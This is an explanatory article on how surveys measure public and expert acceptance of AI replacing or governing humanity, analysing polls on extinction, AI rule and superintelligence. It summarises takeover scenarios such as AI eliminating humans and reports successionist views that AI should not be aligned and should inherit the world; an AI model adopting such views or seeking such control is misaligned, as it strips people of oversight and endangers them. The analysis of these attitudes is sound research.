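# Public and technologist acceptance of AI replacing humanity

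## What counts as AI replacing humanity, and what counts as accepting it?

Artificial intelligence may come to do nearly everything people do, and do it better. Most public debate about that prospect is about how to keep humans safe and in charge. A smaller debate is about whether humans have to stay in charge, or continue to exist at all. Some philosophers, engineers and executives have said they could accept, or would welcome, a future in which AI carries on civilisation in humanity's place. Pollsters and psychologists have started to ask the public about versions of this idea. Their results are easy to misread, because "AI replacing humanity" can refer to several very different futures, and "accepting" one of them can mean anything from indifference to devoting one's life to bringing it about.

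### Five outcomes

The plainest case is violent extinction, as when an AI releases an engineered virus that kills everyone. In a peaceful dying out, people have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left, and AI successors (AIs that continue civilisation after humans have died out or lost their leading place) keep the laboratories and concert halls running. In a handover, humans stay alive but peacefully transfer major decisions to AI, as when parliaments vote to let an AI write the laws and set the budgets. In coexistence, humans and superior AIs live side by side and neither replaces the other, as when a human town governs itself beside a city of machines. In merging, humans become partly or wholly machine. For example, a woman replaces failing brain tissue with circuits, and her grandchildren live entirely as software.

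The physicist Max Tegmark described 12 possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. In the scenario called Conquerors, AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method humans don't understand. In Descendants, AIs also replace humans, but they allow a graceful exit, and people come to see them the way proud parents see a child who is smarter than they are. Both scenarios end with AIs in control of a world without humans, but they differ in how the humans go and how they feel about it. Someone who objects only to the killing would not object to Descendants, while someone who thinks the world should have people in it would object to both.

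Benevolent Dictator and Libertarian Utopia differ in who makes the decisions. In Benevolent Dictator, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In Libertarian Utopia, property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running as software) and superintelligences (AIs far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Innovation Vista's summary of Tegmark's chapter classifies both as peaceful coexistence, along with Zookeeper, in which an omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. That category is much too wide for measuring attitudes, because a person might welcome AI neighbours but refuse an AI ruler.

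The list has no separate scenario for merging; cyborgs and uploads appear as residents of utopias in other scenarios. Several of the remaining scenarios (1984, Reversion, Self-destruction) involve no superintelligence. Protector God is an awkward case because its AI steers events so discreetly that many people doubt it exists, and no opinion poll could detect such a handover.

Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decision-making across global society could soon pass from humans to machines, but "key" is vague. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a usable test by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They note that people can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a city that lets software time its traffic lights can still decide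 that it wants fewer cars. By this definition, a full handover has happened once people can no longer set or change the highest-level goals. This could happen without a vote, because human influence could also erode gradually, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

People also define "humanity" differently. Some philosophers include any intelligent descendants of ours, biological or not, and by that definition the Descendants scenario involves no human extinction. Two people who tell a pollster that humanity must survive can therefore have incompatible futures in mind.

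### Four attitudes

In ordinary talk and in much research, "acceptance" shifts between four meanings: expecting an outcome, tolerating it while preferring something else, judging it good, and trying to bring it about. *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability* (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024) reviews how scholars of energy technology use the term and finds that a common definition covers both a positive response to a project and mere tolerance of it. It also cites a warning that people accept many kinds of unwanted outcomes once they are faced with them. Researchers can ask a wind farm's neighbours about it again after it is built, but nobody has yet lived under AI successors, so people asked about them can only guess how they would react.

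The measured level of acceptance can vary widely with the definition used. Agora Energiewende's *Akzeptanzdimensionen & -bedingungen*, a chart on energy projects, sorts people by attitude (positive or negative) and behaviour (passive or active). It shows that 71% approve of the project but do nothing, 11% actively support it, 15% dislike it but do not resist, and 3% resist. Acceptance is therefore 97% if it means not resisting, 82% if it means approving, and 11% if it means actively supporting.

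That chart leaves out expectation, which causes most of the difficulty in judging who accepts replacement by AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule permanently. The employee said this was "not my preferred outcome", but that nothing else seemed possible after superintelligence and it was much better than everyone dying. The employee expects and tolerates this outcome but does not approve of it. Because the employee's job may still help bring it about, "working towards" an outcome has to mean aiming at it, not just contributing to it. One anonymous remark cannot show how common this attitude is, although Teslo found it not unusual in San Francisco.

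Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, adds to the confusion by defining the new term "handoverism" as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI. Teslo's acquaintance fits this definition by predicting the handover, but nothing in the conversation shows that they endorse it.

Now take an invented respondent, Ruth, who expects handover, would tolerate coexistence and rejects succession. Suppose that three pollsters call in the same week.

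- One asks whether AI will be making most major decisions for society by 2060. Ruth says yes, and a careless headline writer counts Ruth among those who accept rule by AI.
- Another asks whether Ruth could live in a world shared with AIs far more capable than humans. Ruth says yes again, and this pollster records someone at ease with superintelligence. "Resigned to it" would be closer.
- The last asks whether it would be acceptable for humans to die out peacefully if AIs carried civilisation on. Ruth says no and goes down as an opponent.

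Ruth has answered honestly each time and has not changed position, but nobody has found out whether Ruth would tolerate the handover that Ruth expects. A pollster could try to find out by offering a choice between AI rule and extinction. Ruth would presumably pick AI rule, as would nearly anyone who wants to live, but that would only show that Ruth prefers it to extinction, not that Ruth finds it acceptable.

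### Why a risk estimate says nothing about approval

The best-known survey question on AI and extinction asks for a forecast. One version, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, asked how likely they thought future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the organisers of an event at Harvard put an adapted version to their audience, the median answer was in the 40–60% range.

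Neither number measures what the respondents want. Someone who campaigns against AI successors and someone who longs for them can both answer 50%. A person's attitude to a prospect depends on how likely they think it is and how good or bad they think it would be, but the question covers only likelihood. It also combines dying out and losing power, so an answer doesn't show which outcome the respondent has in mind, and they might feel quite differently about the two.

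### How the surveys work

A representative poll can estimate what share of a population holds a view. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling explains that Pew, an American polling organisation, picks home addresses at random and recruits by post, so that nobody can sign themselves up. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members sampled for a June 2026 survey responded, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin on an evenly split question is roughly 1/√*n*, or 1.7 points here. The margin covers only random variation in who is sampled, not errors caused by confusing questions or by the absence of people who never joined the panel or later dropped out. Once Pew counts those people, the response rate is 3%. Pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population,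 but they can do this badly.

Respondents in a self-selected survey choose to take part, as did the Harvard audience and the readers who accepted the invitation on Conn's page to share their thoughts about the future on a website. Their answers can show which views exist and what reasons people give for them, but not what share of the public holds each view.

A further problem with online opt-in panels, which anyone can join for a reward, is that bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a test on 11,114 American respondents in which 18% said yes to at least one of four things that almost certainly nobody in the sample had done, including 10% who claimed to have visited the International Space Station. According to Pew's *Q&A*, opt-in polls can come close to the truth on a broad matter such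 as approval of the president, but they have gone wrong on rare behaviours and beliefs. If acceptance of human extinction is rare, and an opt-in poll puts it at 8%, many of that 8% may be bogus respondents.

Vignette studies test which details of a situation change people's judgement. Respondents read short descriptions, and the researcher varies the details systematically. One version might have humanity die out painlessly and by consent, another painlessly but without consent. If the researcher assigns versions at random, a difference in the average rating comes from the detail that changed. The number of versions grows fast as details are added. Two details with two settings each make four vignettes, while one detail with two settings and three with four settings make 128, an example from *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, a vignette experiment on mothers. Researchers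 then show each person only a subset, which leaves them unable to estimate some effects. Respondents also tire, so *The attractiveness of jobs in the German care sector* follows advice to use at most nine varying details and ten vignettes per person. It also notes a more basic limit, that people are judging hypothetical situations. People judging a care job can at least draw on experience, which they can't do when judging the replacement of humanity.

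A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. In the usual form, described in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), each respondent sees two or more profiles with randomly drawn features and has to choose one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method to study AI regulation. In that study, 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals, for a total of 256,302 profiles. Analysts report two main quantities. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of profiles with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over all other features. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when a feature switches from a reference setting to another.

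*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cautions that neither of these effects measures what a majority prefers. The AMCE mixes how many people lean each way with how strongly they lean. Suppose that making a transition to AI gradual raises the chance of choosing it by 5 percentage points for 60% of people and lowers it by 40 points for the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 40 = −13 points, even though most people prefer a gradual transition.

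When people must pick one of two profiles, they pick the average profile half the time, however much they detest both options. A forced-choice experiment could therefore show that people prefer conscious successors to unconscious ones without showing whether they would accept either. The hiring study avoided this problem by also asking people to rate acceptability on a five-point scale.

None of these designs determines who the respondents are. A researcher can run a conjoint experiment on a representative sample or on a panel full of fake respondents.

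### The word "successionism"

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, and versions of it vary widely in strength. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* starts from a mild version, in which a utilitarian (who judges outcomes by the wellbeing in them) should be OK with an AI replacing us if it really did maximise value. The essay rejects this conclusion out of a preference for one's own kind, but grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. Writing in Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel used the word for a much stronger view. The successionists Samuel describes think that AI is humanity's rightful heir, that it is wrong to restrain it or even to align it with human values, and that people should hand over the world even if humanity goes extinct.

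*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, uses "successionism" for ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Because it includes "inevitable", this definition can cover forecasts of replacement as well as approval of it. Kulveit, who thinks these ideologies are false and dangerous, also observes that people defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then behave as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. The difference between these two claims matters for any survey.

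In *'AI Successionism' Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects to the term "successionism" because it draws attention to people who want separate, autonomous AIs to displace humans and obscures a larger group who want altered humans to do so. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, and some of them strongly object to successionism because they want the new beings to be extensions of themselves. For example, Torres thinks Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is probably not a successionist, but Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence.

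Torres then separates a "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans live alongside these posthumans, from a "replacement view", on which they do not, and calls the first totally implausible. Torres argues that posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and a drain on resources, and so would have no reason to keep them. The objection is sound as a point about vocabulary, because a survey with questions only about AIs taking over will miss people who reject that but look forward to a world of uploads. The argument about what posthumans would do is weaker evidence of anyone's attitude, because it is Torres's own forecast. People who want to merge and expect unmodified humans to be left in peace may be badly wrong about what will happen, but they have not approved of replacing those humans.

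## Would the public accept AI successors if humans died out?

Researchers do not seem to have asked the public, in a poll or an experiment, to judge a future in which humans are gone and AI successors carry on civilisation. They have asked whether human extinction would be bad, without mentioning what might come after it, and whether people want superintelligence or would build it despite the danger. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, but it covered the futures that AI companies describe as success, in which people are still alive.

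The closest attempt was a survey of philosophers. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres asked philosophers to answer roughly 50 questions, on topics including what to think if a new human species replaced the present one. Torres said in the comments that most of the questions assumed "terminal extinction", in which the population falls permanently to zero and leaves no successors. Others dealt with *Homo sapiens* turning into a posthuman species, which is closer to merging. Neither scenario includes AIs that outlive humanity, and no results appear to have been published.

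### Extinction with no successor mentioned

The best baseline comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), in which three groups of people judged whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
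| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| US, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

All three samples came from online panels (Prolific in the US, Lucid in China), so the percentages are not national estimates. The samples are also small enough that chance alone could move the "bad" figures by 6 to 8 points. Still, the three results agree closely, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) had earlier reported that 78% of an American sample called extinction bad. It is fairly safe to say that most people who answer such surveys think human extinction would be bad and that few think it would be good.

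It is hard to say exactly how few people think human extinction would be good. Only 12, 13 and 17 people in the three samples gave that answer, and some of them may have clicked without reading, a known problem with opt-in panels. If careless respondents choose among the three answers at random, a third of them pick "good", so nearly 20% of the first American sample would have to be careless to produce the entire 6.5% who gave that answer. That seems like a lot, given that Coleman and colleagues had already removed the 13 people (of 198) who failed an attention check. In China they removed 59 of 202, which suggests a more careless pool to begin with. Some of the 42 people presumably meant their answer, but a person can think extinction would be good without having thought about AI, for example because humans are cruel to animals.

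The people who answered "neither" are a much larger group, but we can't assume they all accept the end of humanity. The 2024 study offered only "good", "neither good nor bad" and "bad", so anyone who didn't know, or didn't understand what they were supposed to compare, had no better choice than the middle one. Even professional philosophers did this. One told Daily Nous that they had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many of Torres's questions, perhaps most, because the questions were badly phrased or needed knowledge of the future that nobody has. Another pointed out that "a world without humanity would be good" could mean that such a world would be better than nothing, or that it would be better than a world with humans in it. A member of the public with ten seconds to answer is unlikely to separate the two meanings.

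### What respondents were picturing

In the 2024 study, Coleman and colleagues defined extinction to mean that "no human being will ever live anymore". Strictly, this definition allows for AI successors, so a respondent could have answered with a world of thriving machines in mind.

Hardly any respondents can have been picturing AI successors. When the researchers asked people what they had assumed, most had pictured a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive. They split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. None of the measures described in the article mentions a successor. Advanced AI appears in the wording of two experiments that the team had run in early 2023, but only in a list of possible causes of extinction, alongside nuclear war, an asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic.

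So the 68.6% mostly reflects how people judged a massacre. If humans died out peacefully, the share who would reject AI successors could be higher or lower than 68.6%, and the share who would welcome them could be higher or lower than 6.5%. The reasons people gave show why it is hard to guess which. Coleman and colleagues asked the first American sample to rate possible reasons for thinking extinction good or bad. The strongest reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the breach of a duty to protect future generations, and the suffering of the people dying.

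Suppose that people have fewer and fewer children and AIs carry on after them. This avoids most of the suffering. Whether progress is lost depends on what someone values about it. AIs could keep physics and music going, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who values *people* doing them. The duty to future generations is the hardest of the three to apply, because there would be no future generations unless the AIs count. Some respondents might therefore move from "bad" to "neither" on hearing about successors. Others might like the idea even less than extinction by asteroid, because AIs would take humanity's place.

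Some evidence suggests that people object to extinction for reasons beyond suffering. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they tended to consider both bad. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, an undated conference abstract by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports a test of what people care about besides welfare. It compared a humanity of 1 billion people at a time that lasts 300 years with one of 1 million at a time that lasts 300,000 years. Each contains 300 billion years of human life, with happiness held equal. Someone who cares only about the amount of happy life should be indifferent between them, but people preferred the smaller population that lasts longer.

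This result matters for succession because the easiest argument for AI successors is that they could enjoy as much wellbeing as humans would have, or more. People who want humanity to last for its own sake won't find that sufficient. Participants may want there to be humans for a very long time. Or they may want civilization to continue, with its discoveries and institutions, and chose humans because there was no other way to continue it among the options. AI successors would satisfy only the second wish. The experiment could distinguish the two if it included a third option, a short human history followed by a long AI one, but the abstract doesn't mention one.

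*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. The 25% in the title are those who think extinction is likely but don't rank AI as an important issue. These answers don't necessarily show that those voters are indifferent to extinction or accept being replaced by AI.

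The 2024 American sample shows why that inference is wrong. Two thirds of the 251 participants called human extinction bad, but when Coleman and colleagues had them rank eight issues for society to work on, preventing it came sixth on average, behind law and order and just ahead of transportation. People can think extinction would be terrible and still want the government to fix healthcare first, perhaps because the danger seems distant, because little can be done about it, or because their medical bills are more immediate. Voters who can name only two issues have to leave out even more of what they fear.

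### The readers of *Life 3.0*

One survey did include AI succession among its options. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 respondents to questions that accompanied the book *Life 3.0*. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's 12 scenarios they preferred. In two of those scenarios, Descendants and Conquerors, AIs replace humanity.

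We found no written record of the survey's percentages, either for the question on control or for the scenarios. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the survey, displayed the results as online charts and planned to update them as more people answered.

The 14,866 respondents selected themselves, many of them presumably because they had heard of the book, so even a complete set of figures would be weaker evidence of public opinion than the sample size suggests. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but that margin does not apply to a self-selected sample.

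The form of the scenario question is a further obstacle, because respondents chose a favourite from 12 futures and didn't say which ones they would accept. If 5% had picked Descendants, the share who would accept it could be 5% or 50%, since anyone who would tolerate it but preferred another future would be counted under that one. The question about control could instead overstate acceptance, because a respondent who wants machines in charge may be imagining a benevolent government for a large and happy human population, not AI successors in a world without humans.

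### A show of hands on "godlike" machines

In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis describes taking votes at the end of his public talks on "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build them, into Cosmists (for) and Terrans (against), and that a war between the two would kill billions. He asked audience members whether they personally felt that humanity should build these machines, despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe humanity out.

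De Garis says the vote usually fell between 60/40 in favour and 60/40 against. That would be surprisingly high support for risking everyone's life, but it is very weak evidence of what the public thinks. The paper gives no dates, audience sizes or vote counts, only his recollection of the usual result. The voters had also come to hear a talk about godlike machines, and had just listened to a speaker who found the prospect both magnificent and horrifying.

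The more basic difficulty is that a yes vote is not a vote for extinction. Suppose that a voter thinks the artilects would bring a benefit *B* if they turned out friendly, that extinction would be a loss *L*, and that the chance of extinction is *p*. If the voter simply weighs the two, the answer is yes whenever

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Someone who considers extinction nine times as bad as friendly artilects would be good votes yes if they put the risk below 10%, and no if they put it higher. They consider extinction equally terrible in both cases. Other yes votes may come from people in the room who think the danger is nonsense, and perhaps from a few who would be content for the artilects to take over. A show of hands doesn't distinguish between these views.

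A no vote is just as hard to interpret, because the question describes machines that decide to exterminate people. Someone could vote no and still accept AI successors if humans died out gently and voluntarily.

In a more recent American survey, from June 2026, 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). The similarity to de Garis's even split is a coincidence. The survey statements didn't mention any risk of extinction, and respondents may well have been thinking of the AI on their phones.

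De Garis also remarks that most people, de Garis included, are highly ambivalent about building artilects. That remark may be more informative than the votes. If everyone in an audience of 50 decided by tossing a coin, the result would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 88% of the time. The reported splits could therefore come from people who could have gone either way as well as from two determined camps.

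### Do people have an opinion to measure?

Most people have never been asked what should happen after humans die out, so in any survey on the subject they may be making up their answers on the spot. If they are, a slightly different question would get a different answer. They may also be thinking of different events. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that by "the end of the world" some people mean human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some a transformation that could lead to a utopia.

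The data from Coleman and colleagues contain a small sign that some people's opinions about extinction aren't firm. Their 2024 survey asked whether extinction would be good, bad or neither, and then how bad it would be, on a scale from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). Only 66.1% called it bad, but 73.7% then chose a number above the midpoint. So at least 19 of the 251 people declined to call extinction bad and then rated it as quite bad on the next question. The second question may have nudged them by assuming that extinction is bad to some degree, but a firm opinion should withstand that nudge.

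Numerical answers shifted even more. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20% in the control group and 9.5% among those who had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. In a separate experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value (multiplying the chance of an outcome by how good or bad it would be) lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%.

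But neither exercise changed how people divided resources between preventing extinction and things like healthcare and education, and the researchers suggest that these judgements may be relatively fixed. People seem to have a fairly stable sense of how much preventing extinction matters compared with other priorities, but only a vague idea of how likely extinction is. Their attitudes to AI successors are probably on the vaguer side too, since they involve a comparison with something nobody has ever met.

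The easiest precaution for pollsters is to offer "don't know" and "I haven't thought about this" as answers and report how many people choose them. Pollsters can also ask respondents what they are imagining. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A similar open-ended prompt after a question on succession ("Please describe what you pictured") would show whether people imagined humanity dying out peacefully or being killed by machines.

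Pollsters can also vary the wording at random. *Appendix C* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reports an American survey of 2,000 people that did this with a much easier topic. Respondents saw a statement that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Average agreement hardly differed between versions, and the share answering "don't know" ranged from 9.6% to 13.3%. This is reassuring because it suggests that the choice of term made little difference. However, nearly everybody supports careful management in general, and the similar answers could also mean that respondents didn't pay attention to the term.

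Random assignment is important here because comparing separate surveys can't isolate the effect of wording. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave far higher risk estimates than AI researchers had, but the two surveys differed in wording, answer format and the kind of people asked, and were more than two years apart. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. The Harvard organisers also surveyed their audience again after the event, which is a useful way to see whether arguments change people's opinions. However, a change could mean either that people had no real opinion beforehand or that they had one and changed it for a good reason.

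A cleaner test is to ask the same people the same question a few weeks later, with no event in between. If everyone in the first American sample had picked an answer at random each time, in the proportions 68.6%, 24.9% and 6.5%, about 54% would have given the same answer twice (0.686² + 0.249² + 0.065² ≈ 0.54). Agreement of 60% would therefore be only slightly better than chance. The most informative answers would come from the people who first said "good", because only about one in 15 of them would say it again by chance. If most of them did, there would be a real minority who held that view.

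The missing experiment would be simple. Half the respondents would read that humanity dies out painlessly over several generations and that nothing follows. The other half would read the same account, except that AIs carry on civilisation. Everyone would then say whether the outcome was good, bad or neither, or that they didn't know. If about 69% called the first version bad, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference would require roughly 360 people per version, or 720 in all. Coleman and colleagues recruited more than that for the experiment about the city.

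## Would the public accept superintelligent AI that governs or lives beside people?

Pollsters have asked much more about futures in which people are still alive. The most direct questions are in the Blue Rose Research poll that Teslo reported in November 2026. Most of its roughly 2,000 American respondents didn't want the futures that AI companies describe as success.

| Answer, as Teslo summarises it | Share | Everyone else, including the unsure |
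|---|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% | 28% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% | 32% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% | 33% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% | 41% |
| Would press a button to stop AI advancing | 58% | 42% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% | 55% |

The last column overstates how many people would accept each future, because it includes people who had no opinion. The survey also asked about a world without work, which 65% were against and 20% were in favour of, while 15% were unsure. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the majorities.

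### AI rulers, AI neighbours and AI companies

These answers mix at least two attitudes, since people may object to a handover to AI or to living beside it. Distrust of the companies that would build the AI is probably a third.

The evidence is clearest on AI rule, because people resist giving AI even much smaller powers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults from the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI kept out entirely. People were more willing to let AI assist, with 34% allowing this in hiring and 26% in parole decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a similar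 pattern in a German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants considered AI more legitimate when it supported human officials than when it replaced them, and they consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate.

Acceptance of coexistence is harder to assess, because people can oppose legal rights for AI and still be willing to live beside it, as they live beside dogs that can't own property. The question about whether superintelligent agents should exist is more relevant, and it is the only one in the table without a majority for the restrictive answer. 68% of respondents want humans to make all major decisions but only 45% want no superintelligent agents, so at least 23% hold the first view but not the second. Some of them may be unsure, but others may be willing to share the world with superintelligent AIs that don't govern it.

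They may also be picturing AI as a servant. In Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 85% of Americans wanted AI to be subservient to humans. That wish is compatible with a superintelligent agent that follows orders, but not with one that lives beside people as a free and superior being.

In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults how they felt about AI at three levels of intelligence, without saying who would be in charge.

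| AI compared with the average human | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 47% | 38% |
| Equally intelligent | 37% | 50% |
| More intelligent | 26% | 60% |

More intelligent AI made people uneasy even when there was no mention of it making decisions. But "more intelligent than the average human" is a far lower bar than superintelligence, and in 2023 most people had little experience of AI. By February 2025, the British public wanted to ban "smarter than human" AI, according to *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025).

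The wording of some polls lets distrust of companies affect the results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered American voters surveyed in September 2026 opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Someone who would trust a public laboratory to build it could also answer that they were opposed. Such people may be common, because many people distrust AI companies more than their products. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs surveys on AI across many countries, reports that 36.9% of participants distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots.

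Ownership matters to people as well. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports another Blue Rose survey, in which 12,000 Americans imagined robots and AI doing almost all paid work. The most popular answer on ownership was that every citizen should have an equal share of the machines. Most respondents still didn't welcome a life of doing what interested them instead of working. Fairer ownership might therefore remove one objection but not the other, though pollsters would have to ask about a world with equal shares to find out.

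### Reasons not to build it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which ran the *Life 3.0* survey, paid more attention to people's reasons in a 2025 poll. FLI has a stake in the answers because it has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and public consent. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's poll of 2,000 American adults for FLI, conducted in September and October. Respondents first read a definition of "superhuman AI" (systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks) and read that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. They then judged whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to develop it.

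| Risk | Good reason not to develop superhuman AI |
|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

The 65% for decision-making shows that worry about losing a say in decisions is widespread among Americans, but not how much it matters to them compared with the other worries. Human extinction drew a similar level of objection, probably because many respondents were expressing the same general feeling about AI in all six answers. 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others were probably confused by being asked whether something terrible is a good reason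 not to do something. Among people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do, only 48% called extinction a good reason, compared with 79% of the highest scorers.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents think superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 30% said never. The other 34% might not object to superhuman AI that stays under control, but a handover would give up that control. Blue Rose's 45% for "no superintelligent agents" is well above 30%. The two polls differ in date, method and wording, but offering the answer "only once it's safe" also gives respondents less reason to choose "never".

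### Would a better AI change people's minds?

Teslo reads the Blue Rose results as a rejection of futures in which AI goes well. Teslo thinks people sense that these futures would strip them of the influence they now have through their work and their place in institutions, a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

This reading assumes that respondents accepted the optimistic premise, but there is reason to doubt it. In an earlier Blue Rose survey, 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people. In the September 2026 voter survey, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of American adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. A person with these expectations who reads about "a world run by superintelligent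 AI" may well imagine a tyrant, in which case rejecting that world would be weak evidence that they would reject a benevolent AI ruler.

A better test is whether people still refuse when they assume the AI is good at the job. CIP tested this in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because they are the ones affected by it, an objection that more accurate AI wouldn't answer.

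An even larger majority of Europeans, 90%, preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025). The survey covered more than 3,000 adults in ten countries.

Both results support Teslo's reading, with some caveats. An accurate AI isn't necessarily kind, so some of CIP's participants may still have feared its motives. They also don't represent the world's population, since CIP recruited them online and 67% were under 35. And part of what looks like rejection of AI rule is reluctance to let anybody else decide. When CIP asked about decisions in their community, only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, compared with 3.7% who wanted an AI to do it. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

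Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. That is about ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them. A headline about the 36.6% could easily suggest that over a third of people want to be governed by AI, but most of them presumably think that an AI would do the job better and still don't want it to have the job. (CIP's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a similar statement about local representatives. That may be a mix-up, because CIP elsewhere reports 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.)

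### Polls in which AI government is popular

Some surveys have found far more support. In the best known, from 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about giving parliamentary seats to AI. The university's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that 51% of Europeans and 31% of Britons were in favour. According to NBC Washington, 75% were in favour in China, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, while 60% were opposed in the United States, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany.

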